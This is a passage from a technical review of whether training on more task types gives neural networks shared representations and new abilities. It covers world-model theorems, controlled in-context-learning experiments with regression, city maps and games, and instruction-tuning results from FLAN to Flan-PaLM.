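Vafidis and colleagues then trained several kinds of network on such questions, including small versions of the design used in GPT-2. To test the representations, they froze each network and trained a simple linear decoder to read out the hidden quantities. With two quantities, they trained the decoder on three quarters of the possible values and tested it on the remaining quarter. For one type of network, the decoder's estimates accounted for 96% of the variation in that quarter, compared with 97% when it had trained on all four. However, only the decoder was new to the remaining quarter, because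 the network itself had trained on the full range. Results were poor when there were fewer questions than quantities and generally good once there were at least as many, although some networks improved more gradually.

Noise also partly substituted for variety. Networks trained on three questions with extra noise could represent the quantities as well as networks trained on twelve with less noise. The number of task types is therefore not the only influence on how much structure a network learns, even in a setting designed to show its effect.

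This is the strongest of the theoretical results, because it shows what a system must represent, not just what would be efficient to represent. But the tasks share structure from the start, since every question concerns the same few quantities. If twenty tasks each depended on a different quantity, a system would have to represent all twenty, but it could do so in twenty unconnected parts.

The theorem establishes that information about the hidden quantities is present somewhere in the system, but not that the system computes it once and uses it for every task, even when the tasks are closely related. The proof recovers these quantities from the agent's answers alone, so it would apply equally to a set of separate networks that each answered one question. Their combined activity would contain the full estimate, although no network used anything another had learned.

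Vafidis and colleagues also stress that the tasks need to constrain the representation simultaneously. Networks that do one task at a time, with the context determining which, typically don't develop disentangled representations. A language model that summarises a report in one conversation and writes code in another may be closer to these networks than to an agent answering twenty questions about the same scene.

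### What is left to experiment

The theory supports the second premise only under certain conditions. When tasks depend on common features, and data or capacity is scarce, a network that shares those features will do better than one that learns each task separately. Adding task types increases the advantage of sharing only if the new tasks use the same features, and it makes those features more useful for other tasks only if the training tasks depend on different aspects of them.

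Whether real networks respond to that pressure to share structure is an empirical question. Large language models have a lot of capacity, and a lot of data for common tasks, so they might be able to learn separate solutions with little disadvantage. Some networks produce the right outputs from fractured representations, in which unconnected parts handle what should be one concept. But a bias towards simple solutions could lead even a very large network to share structure across tasks. Controlled experiments can help answer the question, such as one that uses maps of cities to test the multitask scaling hypothesis.

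## The proof that a competent general agent contains a model of its environment

Vafidis and colleagues' theorem concerns systems that answer several questions about one scene. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved a related result about agents that act in *General agents contain world models*. If an agent can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals, its choices contain enough information to reconstruct how its environment behaves. The agent therefore contains a world model, a prediction of how the environment's state changes after each action, even if nobody designed it to have one.

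The result bears on an old dispute over whether intelligent behaviour requires an internal representation of the world. In 1991, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that it could come from reacting to the world directly, and many successful agents since then have had no explicit model. The result is also the closest theory comes to the reasoning in INSYTE, because it connects competence at some goals with knowledge that could be used for others.

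### Goals, depth and failure rate

The environment in the proof has a finite number of states and actions, and a fixed probability for every transition. For example, pressing the reset button (the action) on a stalled machine (the state) might restart it with probability 0.3. The agent can always see which state the environment is in, and it can eventually get from any state to any other.

The simplest goal is to reach a certain state, either immediately or eventually. Richens and colleagues combine such goals into sequences, in which the agent has to achieve each sub-goal before starting the next. A goal can also include alternative sequences, of which the agent needs to complete only one. The depth of a goal, *n*, is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

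The paper's example is a maintenance robot faced with a faulty machine. It can repair the machine through a fixed series of actions, each of which must work, or it can find an engineer and report the fault. Suppose the repair has five steps that each work 90% of the time, so the whole repair works 59% of the time, and the robot has a 70% chance of finding an engineer. If it has time for only one option, it should look for the engineer.

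For every goal up to depth *n*, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent, where δ is the agent's maximum failure rate. The best possible robot succeeds 70% of the time, so a robot with δ = 0.1 has to succeed at least 63% of the time and can't choose the repair. A robot with δ = 0.2 has to succeed only 56% of the time, so it could choose either.

### How an agent's choices reveal a model

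If a robot with δ = 0.1 goes to look for an engineer, we can infer that the repair isn't much more likely to succeed than the search. The proof uses the same kind of inference, with goals that each reveal something about a single probability.

Suppose an observer wants to know how often the reset button works. The observer gives the agent a goal that it can achieve in two ways: over ten presses, the machine must restart either at most *k* times or more than *k* times. The agent commits to one of these with its first action. If the button works 30% of the time, the chances are:

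| *k* | At most *k* restarts | More than *k* restarts | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 | More than *k* |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 | More than *k* |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | At most *k* |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 | At most *k* |

The best possible agent switches from one choice to the other when *k* reaches 3, so the observer can infer that the button works between about 26% and 36% of the time. An agent with δ = 0.1 must also switch at 3, while one with δ = 0.4 could switch at 2 or 3, which makes the estimate less precise. Goals with more presses narrow the range. The observer needs only the agent's first action for each goal, and can recover the whole model by repeating the procedure for every combination of state, action and outcome.

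Each press adds two sub-goals, pressing the button in the right state and getting the specified result, so a goal with 50 presses has a depth of 101. Theorem 1 states that the error in the estimate of a transition probability *P* is at most

$$\left|\hat{P} - P\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For *P* = 0.5, this gives:

| Depth *n* | Maximum error, δ = 0.1 | Maximum error, δ = 0.9 |
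|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.24 | 0.71 |
| 101 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| 1,001 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

An error bound of 0.71 rules nothing out when the true probability is 0.5, because no estimate can then be off by more than 0.5. But at a depth of 1,001, even an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible agent must contain a fairly accurate model.

The guarantee is weaker for rare events. If *P* = 0.01, δ = 0.1 and *n* = 101, the error can be as large as 0.015, which is more than the probability itself. The agent could treat a one-in-a-hundred accident as impossible and still meet the theorem's competence standard, so the theorem doesn't show that a capable agent knows about rare hazards.

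### Agents that look one step ahead

The bound in Theorem 1 is useless at depth 1. Richens and colleagues show in Theorem 2 that this is due to the nature of agents that pursue only immediate outcomes, rather than a weakness of the proof. Even if such an agent is optimal for every goal it can achieve in one step, its choices put no limits on what any individual transition probability could be.

An agent only has to know which action is best to choose well one step ahead. Suppose a machine has two buttons. The agent should press the first whether the buttons work 90% and 80% of the time or 20% and 10% of the time. Pressing the first is also consistent with both buttons working equally often, whatever the rate, because either choice is then equally good.

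The theorem requires goals with several steps, and adding more one-step goals doesn't meet that requirement. In an environment with 20 states, an agent could aim to reach any of over a million sets of states in its next step, and it could be optimal for all of these goals without needing a model. This is a problem for the idea that more tasks lead to more shared structure.

### An experiment with imperfect agents

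Theorem 1 requires the agent to be reasonably good at every goal up to a certain depth, and few real agents would be. Richens and colleagues therefore tested agents that did not meet this requirement, since each failed completely at some goals. The agents learned from between 500 and 10,000 steps of random exploration in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, with ten agents for each amount of exploration.

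A simplified version of the procedure still recovered usable models. With goals of depth up to 50, the average error in the transition probabilities was 0.157 for agents with 500 steps of experience and 0.034 for those with 10,000. Agents that could handle deeper goals yielded more accurate models, and the error fell at about the rate the theorem predicts. Nayebi has since proved a version of the theorem that requires a low failure rate only on average over the test goals, which helps to explain why total failure at a few goals barely reduced the models' accuracy.

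The agents in the experiment had explicit models by design. They estimated the transition probabilities from experience and planned with the estimates, so the experiment can't show that an agent built without a model would acquire one. It is still a fair test of whether an observer can recover a model from choices alone, because the recovery procedure didn't have access to the agents' models.

### How many goals fix a model

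Richens and colleagues suggest that their theorem could explain emergent capabilities. To do well at its training goals, an agent has to learn a model of its environment. An accurate model is enough, in principle, to work out how to achieve any well-defined goal in that environment, including goals that never came up in training. The training goals can be a small subset of these, because for each transition the proof needs only about as many goals as the longest goal has attempts, rather than every goal up to depth *n*.

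This closely resembles INSYTE's explanation, with a world model in place of general principles. However, the set of goals is small only compared with the enormous number of possible goals. According to Nayebi, the number needed for a complete model is proportional to the number of attempts times the number of actions times the square of the number of states. With 50 attempts, 5 actions and 20 states, that is about 100,000 goals.

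These 100,000 goals are also very similar: in each one, the agent must choose whether a certain action will have a certain result often or rarely. They would probably count as variants of one task type on INSYTE's scale, so an agent that is "general" in the theorem's sense could score 1 out of 5 for breadth. The theorem requires goals that test every part of the environment, and a system could handle many task types without meeting that requirement.

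An agent's model can omit parts of the environment that its goals don't involve. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026) proves that an agent competent at a limited set of intended outcomes contains a partial model, which covers the actions relevant to those outcomes.

But having more than one goal matters. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) shows how little an observer can learn about the environment from an agent that is optimal for a single goal. The information in the agent's policy, the rule by which it chooses actions, is the number of states multiplied by the logarithm of the number of actions. For 20 states and 5 actions, that is about 46 bits, far too few to specify the environment's 1,900 independent transition probabilities.

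The number of goals needed also depends on how random the environment is. Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, studied agents that learn Q-values, which estimate how much reward will follow from each action in each state. Q-values give an observer more information than the agent's choices alone. In a simulated set of four rooms, one training goal was enough for a nearly perfect model when each move always had the same result. Four were enough when simulated wind made the moves uncertain, and 20 when the agent could teleport at random.

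### From containing a model to using it

Broad competence produces new behaviour only if the agent uses its model on a new task. Richens and colleagues say they prove only that the model exists in the agent's policy, not that the agent uses it to plan.

Suppose a lookup table listed the right action for each of the 100,000 test goals in every possible situation. An observer could recover an accurate model of the environment from it, but the table would have no action for a goal that wasn't on the list. Real networks aren't lookup tables, and Richens and colleagues cite studies in which agents without an explicit model seemed to learn to plan. Their theorem applies equally to the table and to these agents, so we can't use it to predict which agents will do something new.

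Letcher and colleagues came closer to testing this step. They trained agents with no built-in model to control a simulated two-joint arm, using only four goals, each of which was a position for the fingertip to reach. They then searched for the model of the arm that was most consistent with each agent's Q-values. The extracted models were very accurate, even though the Q-values were not.

They then trained new policies entirely inside the extracted models, for three goals that were new to the agents: reaching a point twice as far from the centre, putting the joints at certain angles, and moving the joints at certain speeds. On the real simulator, the new policies did almost as well as the best possible ones. The success with speeds is the most striking, because the original rewards depended only on position.

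This is good evidence that training on a few goals can give an agent enough information for quite different ones. But the information wasn't sufficient by itself, because the original agents did not set the joints to the right speeds. Letcher and colleagues call these "hidden generalisation capabilities", and they might not have been discovered without outside help. The researchers extracted the model, wrote down the new goal and ran a separate program to work out a policy.

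Whether a model leads to behaviour the agent wasn't trained for therefore depends on how the agent is built. An agent that plans with its model whenever it receives a goal, like those in Richens and colleagues' experiment, can attempt a new goal immediately. An agent that only learned which actions to take for its training goals may need more training first, though the model it already contains might help it learn faster. Similarly, networks can predict orbits without learning mechanics.

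### Randomness and hidden states

The theorem's assumptions about the environment exclude much of the real world. The agent must be able to get from any state to any other, so none of its actions can be irreversible. This rules out a robot that could wreck a machine beyond repair. The theorem also assumes that transition probabilities don't change over time. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent can be optimal for every goal in one environment and still lack the causal knowledge it would need to adapt to a different one.

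They also assumed that the agent never chooses at random and always sees the true state. Cifuentes (2026) removed both assumptions in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*.

An agent that chooses at random reveals less. In the reset-button example, an agent that tossed a coin for its first action would succeed at least half as often as the best possible agent, because it would pick the better option half the time, but its choices would contain no information about the button. Cifuentes therefore requires δ to be below 0.5. The error still shrinks as the goals get deeper, but the bound on it is looser. With *P* = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and a depth of 101, the bound is 0.12 instead of 0.07.

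The same result holds when the agent can't see the true state, even in an environment where every state looks identical. Such an agent can never tell where it is, but the test goals have no time limit, so if it moves at random it will eventually press the button in the right state as many times as the goal requires. The only decision that matters is the first one, between "at most *k*" and "more than *k*", and for that the agent needs to know how often the button works.

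Cifuentes acknowledges that this result depends on defining the goals in terms of the true states, which the agent can't see. If the goals referred to the agent's observations instead, an agent in a world where everything looked the same could be optimal without knowing anything about that world. A penalty for taking too long might also break the proof. So the theorem shows that an agent still needs the right probabilities for these particular goals when states are hidden, but it is weak evidence about robots or assistants that have to act on incomplete information.

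In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) consider what such an agent has to remember when it faces several environments without being told which one it is in. For instance, two machines might look identical when they stall, but one needs a reset and the other needs a new fuse. A robot that handles both well must remember something different in each case, such as the noise the machine made earlier. Yamin and colleagues prove that this difference in memory is necessary, but also that an agent can tell the environments apart without having a full model of either. For a full model, its memory must also contain enough to predict how well each action would serve a range of additional goals that test that action's immediate effects.

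Cifuentes's most useful result for the question of breadth is that the goals need only two alternatives, a run of successes or a run of failures. The original proof uses goals with a vast number of alternatives, because it counts every order in which the successes and failures could occur. If the button works 30% of the time, one success (0.30) is less likely than three failures in a row (0.34) but more likely than four (0.24). An optimal agent's choices between these options place the probability between about 0.28 and 0.32. For agents that don't choose at random, the error also falls faster with depth than in Theorem 1. An agent can therefore be much less general than Richens and colleagues assumed and still have to contain a model.

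### Competence and training

All these theorems make assumptions about what an agent can do, not about how it learned to do it. An agent that trained on ten goals and one that trained on a million both contain a model if they perform well enough on the test goals. If an agent never trained on some of those goals, it has already generalised, and the theorems don't explain how. They also don't imply that training on more tasks will make an agent competent. When transfer between tasks is negative, training on more of them can make the agent less competent.

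Letcher and colleagues offer some evidence about training. They found a correlation of −0.98 between the performance of their arm-controlling agents and the error in the agents' models, so the better agents had more accurate models. But they varied performance by changing the size of the network, while keeping the same four training goals. They also report that an agent's model improves with the number of goals. This supports an effect of coverage more directly, although the goals in their four-room environment were all variants of one task.

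## Controlled experiments on how many tasks a model needs

Researchers can use small artificial problems to test directly whether training on more tasks makes a network better at new ones. They generate every example themselves, so they can set the number of tasks exactly, which nobody can do with web text.

### Regression from a limited list of tasks

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on linear regression. Each task was a set of eight hidden coefficients. For each example, they drew eight random inputs, multiplied each by its coefficient, and summed the results with some noise to get the output. The model received 16 examples of one task in turn and predicted each output from that example's inputs and the earlier examples.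 Its weights stayed fixed at test time, so anything it learned about a new task was in-context learning.

Before training, Raventós and colleagues drew *M* sets of coefficients at random, then trained the model on only those *M* tasks, always with fresh inputs and noise. The main comparison used 128 million training sequences for every *M*, so a model with 64 tasks saw each one about two million times, and one with 32,768 tasks saw each about 3,900 times. They then tested every model on newly drawn coefficients.

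There are two good ways to solve this problem. One is the best possible method if the *M* training tasks are the only tasks that exist. It checks how well each known set of coefficients fits the examples so far, then averages the sets, with more weight on those that fit better:

$$\hat{w}_{\text{list}} = \sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i\, w_i, \qquad p_i \propto \exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j (y_j - w_i \cdot x_j)^2\Big)$$

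Here *w*ᵢ is the *i*-th set of coefficients, *x* and *y* are the inputs and outputs, and σ² is the variance of the noise. The other method, ridge regression, is the best possible if the coefficients could be any values from the distribution the researchers drew them from. It estimates them directly from the examples, with a pull towards zero that weakens as examples accumulate:

$$\hat{w}_{\text{ridge}} = (X^{\top}X + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} X^{\top} y$$

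A simplified case with one coefficient shows the difference. Suppose the list contains two tasks, with coefficients 0.5 and 2, and σ² is 0.25. Every input is 1, and the noise happens to be zero. The two methods then estimate:

| Examples seen | New task (true value 1), list | New task, ridge | Training task (true value 2), list | Training task, ridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 1.98 | 1.60 |
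| 4 | 0.50 | 0.94 | 2.00 | 1.88 |
| 16 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 2.00 | 1.97 |

The list method is almost exactly right about a training task after one example. On the new task, it becomes less accurate with more examples, because they shift all the weight to the nearest task on the list.

### The threshold

With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformers' errors closely matched those of the list method. They were nearly optimal on the training tasks but did poorly on new ones. With more training tasks, they began to do much better than the list method on new tasks, and eventually did about as well as ridge regression.

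Raventós and colleagues located the threshold by training the models on more data without adding tasks. Below about 16,000 tasks, extra training moved a model towards the list method and made it worse at new tasks. Above about 33,000, extra training moved it towards ridge regression.

The researchers also tested the models on new tasks halfway between two training tasks. A model with 32 training tasks did no better on these than the list method, one with 1,024 did better but fell short of ridge regression, and one with 32,768 matched ridge regression. The transformers also outperformed a version of the list method that blurred each task on the list by whatever amount worked best for new tasks, so a blurred memory of the training tasks doesn't explain these results.

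This is the clearest case of wider task coverage producing an untrained ability. The test coefficients were new, so the test tasks can't have appeared in the training data, and every model in the main comparison trained on the same number of sequences. Models above the threshold succeeded on new tasks even though they could have reduced their training error by using the list method instead.

The new ability also reflects a general principle, since one rule gives correct answers for any coefficients. But all 32,768 tasks are variants of one task type, so the experiment shows the benefit of a kind of variety that INSYTE barely counts.

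The threshold also depends on the model and the problem. It roughly doubled each time the number of coefficients doubled, from about 2¹⁴ tasks for 8 coefficients to 2¹⁶ for 32. This growth is modest, since the space of possible tasks grows exponentially. A smaller transformer needed only 2,000 to 4,000 tasks, and making it deeper or wider raised its threshold. Penalising large weights lowered the threshold but also made predictions less accurate. These effects of size and weight penalties are consistent with the idea that a network with room for separate solutions has less need for a shared one.

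### Whether the general solution lasts

More data might eventually undo the general solution. Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, analysed a simpler problem in which each task is a topic, meaning a fixed set of word frequencies. A document draws all its words from one topic, and the model predicts the next word. A specialised model stores the frequencies of every training topic and works out which one the document is using. A general model just counts the words so far and adds one to each count:

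$$\text{probability of word } a = \frac{c_a + 1}{t + K}$$

where *c* is the number of times the word has appeared, *t* is the number of words so far and *K* is the size of the vocabulary. If a word has appeared 9 times in 36 words and the vocabulary has 64 words, its probability is 10 in 100.

The counting rule takes about the same amount of data to learn however many topics there are. Specialising takes more data when there are more topics, because the training words have to outnumber the word frequencies that define the topics. With a vocabulary of 64 words and documents of 128 words, this requires about 16 documents for 32 topics and about 4,000 documents for 8,192 topics. When there are many topics, the counting rule is therefore the better one to learn for a long period of training.

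Small transformers behaved as the theory predicts. With 32 topics, a model's predictions for new topics were worse than assigning every word equal probability. With 8,192 topics, models followed the counting rule on both old and new topics. As the training data grew further, predictions for new topics got worse again. Cagnetta and Christensen conclude that this decline is inevitable unless something limits the model's size or training.

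Their conclusion is hard to reconcile with the regression results, where more data made models above the threshold better at new tasks. A list of 32,768 tasks has about 262,000 coefficients, and the models trained on about two billion outputs. By the same rule of thumb, they should have specialised long before training ended. The transformers may have been too small to store the list accurately, which would fit the effect of model size on the threshold, or the rule for topics may not apply to regression. Which explanation is right matters for large language models, because they have far more capacity to specialise.

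The number of tasks and the length of training also interact in other problems. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) describes models trained on sequences generated by 8 to 1,024 random processes. The models used one of four methods, depending on the number of processes and the stage of training. Two of the methods relied on memorising the processes, and the other two generalised.

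### Range as well as number

Raventós and colleagues drew their training tasks from the whole space of possible tasks. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when training covers only part of that space. They treated the ten coefficients of a regression task as a direction in ten-dimensional space. They trained each model on directions within a set angle of a fixed "pole", then tested it on bands of directions at every angle from the pole. The training limit varied between models from 15° to 180°, which includes every direction.

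Models with a training angle below about 120° did well on new tasks inside their training region and worse outside it. Models with a larger angle did about equally well everywhere, including on tasks almost opposite the pole. The threshold rose to about 135° with noisy data, but stayed at about 120° when Goddard and colleagues changed the number of coefficients or the number of network layers.

A 120° region covers 75% of all directions in three dimensions and about 94% in ten. So the models that generalised everywhere had trained on nearly all of the task space, though the small untrained part included the tasks least like the training ones. The results at smaller angles are more impressive in this respect. A 45° region covers less than 1% of directions in ten dimensions, yet models trained on it did better on distant tasks than the best method that assumes every task lies inside the region.

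Goddard and colleagues then varied the range and the number of tasks together, training 480 models on between 4 and 2,048 tasks each. Models trained on too few tasks failed on new tasks both inside and outside the training range. Models trained on many tasks from a narrow range succeeded on new tasks within that range but failed outside it. Only models trained on enough tasks from a wide enough range did well on the whole space, and the number of tasks alone can't distinguish them from models trained on many tasks from a narrow range.

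Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, proved a related result for a simplified transformer. Suppose some training tasks depend only on colour and others only on size. The model can then solve new tasks that combine colour and size in any proportion, even if no training task combined them. It can't solve a task that depends on weight. With long enough prompts, its error is

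$$q \sin^2\theta + \sigma^2$$

where θ is the angle between the new tasks and the space that the training tasks span, *q* is the number of dimensions in that space and σ² is the noise. The avoidable part of the error is zero for any mixture of familiar features, a quarter of its maximum at 30° and largest at 90°. Experiments with a small GPT-2 model gave the same pattern.

Training on tasks that span the space isn't always enough. The 15° region in Goddard and colleagues' experiment spans the space, because it includes tasks that lean slightly in all ten directions, but models trained on it failed on tasks outside it. Kwon and colleagues' training tasks, by contrast, used every feature substantially. This difference fits Tripuraneni and colleagues' theory, in which the guarantee for new tasks is weaker when the training tasks barely use a feature.

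Training on more tasks can make a model worse at some test tasks. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2025) derived the error of a simplified transformer when training emphasises some features more than others. Error fell as the number of training tasks grew if the test tasks relied on the emphasised features, but it could rise if they relied on neglected ones. A plausible reason is that with more training tasks, the model learns more accurately which features it can usually ignore.

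A simple measure of the mismatch between training and test tasks is the average, across features, of each feature's weight in the test tasks divided by its weight in training. If two features have weights of 1.5 and 0.5 in training, an identical test scores 1 and a test with the weights reversed scores 1.67. Letey and colleagues' full measure also accounts for noise and for the limited number of tasks and examples. In a more realistic two-layer transformer, ordering test sets by this measure almost exactly matched ordering them by the model's error, with a rank correlation of 0.99. They also found that with few training tasks, concentrating on the most important features can be better than copying the mix in the test.

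### Seven tasks about 5,075 cities

Regression experiments vary the tasks within one type. *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (Park, 2026) instead uses seven kinds of question about the same world, a flat map of 5,075 real cities. The questions cover the distance between two cities, the compass direction from one to another, an angle, the area of a triangle, the perimeter of a shape, whether a city lies inside a shape, and whether two line segments cross. The model received only random identification numbers for the cities and the answers to the questions, not the cities' coordinates.

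Park trained small transformers on different combinations of tasks. Each model trained on 42 million examples, regardless of how many tasks it had. Single-task models that learned their task usually contained the cities' coordinates in some form, but they arranged the cities very differently depending on the task. For example, representations from the distance task looked like threads, while those from the compass task formed separate clusters.

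To compare two models, Park used centred kernel alignment (CKA). For each model, this involves making a table of how similar the representations of every pair of cities are, and then measuring how well the two tables agree:

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\langle K, L\rangle}{\lVert K\rVert\,\lVert L\rVert}$$

*K* and *L* are the two tables after subtracting averages. The numerator is the sum of the products of matching entries, and the denominator adjusts for the overall size of the numbers. The score is close to 1 if both models place Paris near London and far from Tokyo, and the positions of every other pair are also similar in both. The models don't have to use the same neurons, because rotating or uniformly scaling a representation doesn't change the score.

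Models trained on two or three tasks had much more similar representations than models trained on one, even when the models being compared shared no tasks. Their average CKA levelled off at about 0.85 in the last three of the six layers. Park describes this as partial evidence for Huh and colleagues' multitask scaling hypothesis. Because the experiment controlled the data, it is better evidence than a comparison of existing models. But nearly all the gain in those layers came from adding a second task, and all seven tasks depend on the same two coordinates, so the same shared solution was best for all of them.

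The crossing task is better evidence that a single model uses one map for several tasks. Models couldn't learn it when trained on it alone, but they learned it when Park paired it with any of the other six tasks. Park suggests that the other task helped by giving the model a usable map of the cities. Some language models likewise learn certain reasoning tasks only when they are trained on other tasks too.

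Kwon and colleagues propose a reason why training on several tasks together helps. In their model, training on two groups of tasks that shared some features was faster than training on one group that covered the same features. The network learned the shared features first, because they appeared in both groups, and then learned the others quickly. When the groups had no features in common, training was no faster.

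### When new knowledge doesn't spread

A model with one map for all its tasks should be easy to update. If it learns where a new city is from questions about angles, it should be able to answer questions about areas too. To test this, Park made up 100 cities in the Atlantic, collectively called Atlantis. Park then fine-tuned a model that had learned all seven tasks, using 100,000 questions about the new cities from a single task and some of the original data so that the model wouldn't forget it.

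After fine-tuning on angles, the model could use the new cities to a significant extent in all the other tasks, but after fine-tuning on distances, it could use them only for distances. Park calls distance a "divergent" task because models trained on it alone had representations unlike those of models trained on other tasks.

Park then fine-tuned the model on every pair of tasks, expecting each pair to do at least as well as the better of its two members. Pairs that included distance often did worse, so adding correct information about distances reduced what the model gained from the other task. The model also stored the new cities in the wrong place. When Park read their coordinates with the method used for the original cities, the errors were nearly ten times as large as after fine-tuning on pairs without distance. A model trained on the new cities from the start represented them as well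 as any others, so the location of Atlantis wasn't the problem.

Park doesn't identify the mechanism, and the link between divergence and poor updating is a correlation across only seven tasks. But the experiment shows that broad training doesn't guarantee that a model will apply what it learns next across its tasks. A team that fine-tunes a system on one task can't assume that the system will improve on its other tasks, even if all the tasks relied on shared structure before.

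### Less closely related tasks

The seven city tasks share an unusually simple basis. In *Studying the Effects of Task Diversity Using Small Mathematical Worlds*, Meng, Yang and colleagues (2026) used tasks with looser connections. One set involved operations on whole numbers, such as adding, finding a remainder or reversing the digits, and the other involved properties of permutations (orderings of a list), such as how often a number is followed by a smaller one. They trained small transformers on 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 tasks with the same number of training steps.

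More tasks generally made the representations richer. Like Vafidis and colleagues, Meng and colleagues tested this with a linear decoder, which in this case predicted properties that the model had never been trained on. For whole numbers, the share of variation that the decoder explained rose from 20% with one task to 37% with 16. For permutations, it rose from 21% with one task to 31% with eight, then fell to 30%. The gain for permutations is small, given that the decoder explained about 22% with an untrained network.

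Results on new tasks were much weaker. Without examples, models that had learned 16 permutation properties answered 17% of questions about other properties correctly, whereas always giving the most common answer would have scored 33%. The information needed to answer was easier to extract from models trained on more tasks, but those models couldn't use it.

A little fine-tuning helped, mainly when the models had already trained on a closely related task. Given 20 examples of subtracting 1 from a number, models with eight earlier tasks reached 72% accuracy, and those with four reached 0.3%. Only the eight included adding 1, and when Meng and colleagues removed it from the eight, accuracy fell to 17%. With 16 tasks, including adding 1, accuracy was only 21%, partly because the models had trained less on each task. Doubling the training raised this to 36%, still well below the 72% reached with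 eight tasks. One relevant task clearly mattered more here than several extra ones, although removing a task also changed how much training the others got, and results varied a lot between runs.

The permutation models also provide a check on Park's similarity scores. Models trained on single properties with no known direct relation had an average CKA of 0.09. In a separate experiment, models trained on four properties each, with no directly related pairs between them, averaged 0.29. Similarity was higher with more properties, as Park found, but still far below Park's 0.85. It also did not rise consistently as Meng and colleagues increased the number of related properties in the two training sets. Models probably converge most when every task depends on the same few quantities, as in the map of cities.

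### Games that level off after eight tasks

In *Generalization to New Sequential Decision Making Tasks with In-Context Learning*, Raparthy, Hambro and colleagues (2023) studied tasks that require a sequence of actions. They trained a transformer to imitate expert players of MiniHack, a set of dungeon games that involve exploring mazes, using tools and avoiding hazards such as lava. They then tested it on unfamiliar games with its weights fixed, giving it either one demonstration or none.

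Average performance on five new games improved as the number of training games rose from one to eight, then levelled off, both with and without a demonstration. Raparthy and colleagues suggest that the benefit of further tasks may depend on how similar they are to the test games. This fits the regression results on range, because a ninth game adds little if it requires the same skills as the first eight. The plateau could also be due to a limit of the model or the method, and the experiment didn't separate these explanations from the effect of similarity.

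The type of training data could matter as much as the number of games. In one comparison, the researchers trained a model on many levels of a single game and tested it on a different game, a labyrinth. Given a demonstration of the labyrinth, the model scored −0.32 on average if each training sequence had contained one playthrough, and 0.78 if each had contained several, so that earlier playthroughs helped predict later ones. One task type was therefore enough for the model to learn a new task from a demonstration, as long as training rewarded using demonstrations.

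The researchers also looked at why the model did poorly on some new games. In some, it usually copied the expert's action correctly but still lost, because one mistake could leave it unable to recover. In others, such as crossing lava, it failed to copy the demonstration at all. It did well in two large mazes without relying on the demonstration, probably because a smaller version was among its training games. Success on a new game could come from learning on the spot or from having practised something similar, and it's impossible to tell which from the overall score.

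### From small models to large ones

The exact thresholds are unlikely to carry over to large language models. The regression threshold changed with the size of the network, the 120° angle changed with the noise, and the plateau at eight games probably depends on which games the researchers chose. Raventós and colleagues say it isn't clear how to divide a collection of text into tasks or measure their diversity, so nobody can say whether a language model is above or below a comparable threshold.

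A larger model has more room to store separate solutions, which raised the number of tasks it needed in the regression experiments. But larger models also usually train on more varied text, which has the opposite effect. Some tasks in that text are much more common than others, whereas most of these experiments gave every task an equal share, so a language model could be well past the threshold for everyday writing but well short of the one for a rare type of legal document.

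The choice of tasks matters as well as their number, and this finding is the most likely to carry over because it recurs in regression, arithmetic and games. The clean switch to a general solution is less certain to carry over, since it appeared where one rule solved every task. Meng and colleagues' tasks were more loosely connected, and transfer between them was only partial and uneven. Summarising a report and writing code probably share some structure, but no single rule solves both.

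## Adding task types to the training of language models and robots

Researchers have run similar experiments on full-size language models and robots by adding tasks to fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, then testing the models on tasks left out of that training. These models have already learned from vast amounts of text or robot data, so the left-out tasks may have appeared in pretraining. An improvement could mean that the model learned something new from the extra tasks, or that those tasks helped it use something it had learned in pretraining.

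### Instruction tuning, from FLAN to Flan-PaLM

Instruction tuning is fine-tuning on many tasks, each phrased as an instruction such as "translate this sentence into French". In 2021, researchers at Google made FLAN by instruction-tuning a language model with 137 billion weights on more than 60 datasets. They sorted the datasets into clusters by task type and held out whole clusters for testing. Average performance on three held-out clusters generally rose as they increased the number of training clusters from one to seven, and showed no sign of levelling off. However, instruction tuning made models with 8 billion weights or fewer worse at held-out tasks, perhaps because the training tasks used up their capacity. In the regression experiments, by contrast, larger networks needed more tasks before they generalised. Pretraining may explain the difference, because a larger pretrained model has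 more knowledge to apply to a new task.

T0, a model with 11 billion weights from the BigScience research collaboration, followed later that year. Its makers increased the number of training datasets from 39 to 49 and then 55. The median score on held-out tasks rose each time, but the model mostly remained just as sensitive to the wording of instructions.

Super-NaturalInstructions (2022) used a much larger collection, with 1,616 tasks of 76 types. It found that performance on held-out tasks rose by roughly the same amount each time the number of training tasks doubled, while having more than about 64 examples per task added little. This is good evidence that task variety matters more than the number of examples per task in instruction tuning.

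Flan-PaLM, also from 2022, had up to 540 billion weights and was fine-tuned on up to 1,836 tasks. Most of the improvement on held-out tests came from the first 282. If each doubling of the number of tasks had added the same amount, going from 282 to 1,836 would have added about half as much as going from 9 to 282, but the actual gain was small. "Scaling Instruction-Finetuned Language Models", the paper that introduced Flan-PaLM, suggests two explanations. One is that the later tasks, which came from Super-NaturalInstructions, weren't different enough from the earlier ones. The other is that instruction tuning mainly teaches a model to express what it learned in pretraining, and a few hundred tasks are enough for that. The second is plausible because fine-tuning used only 0.2% as much computation as pretraining.

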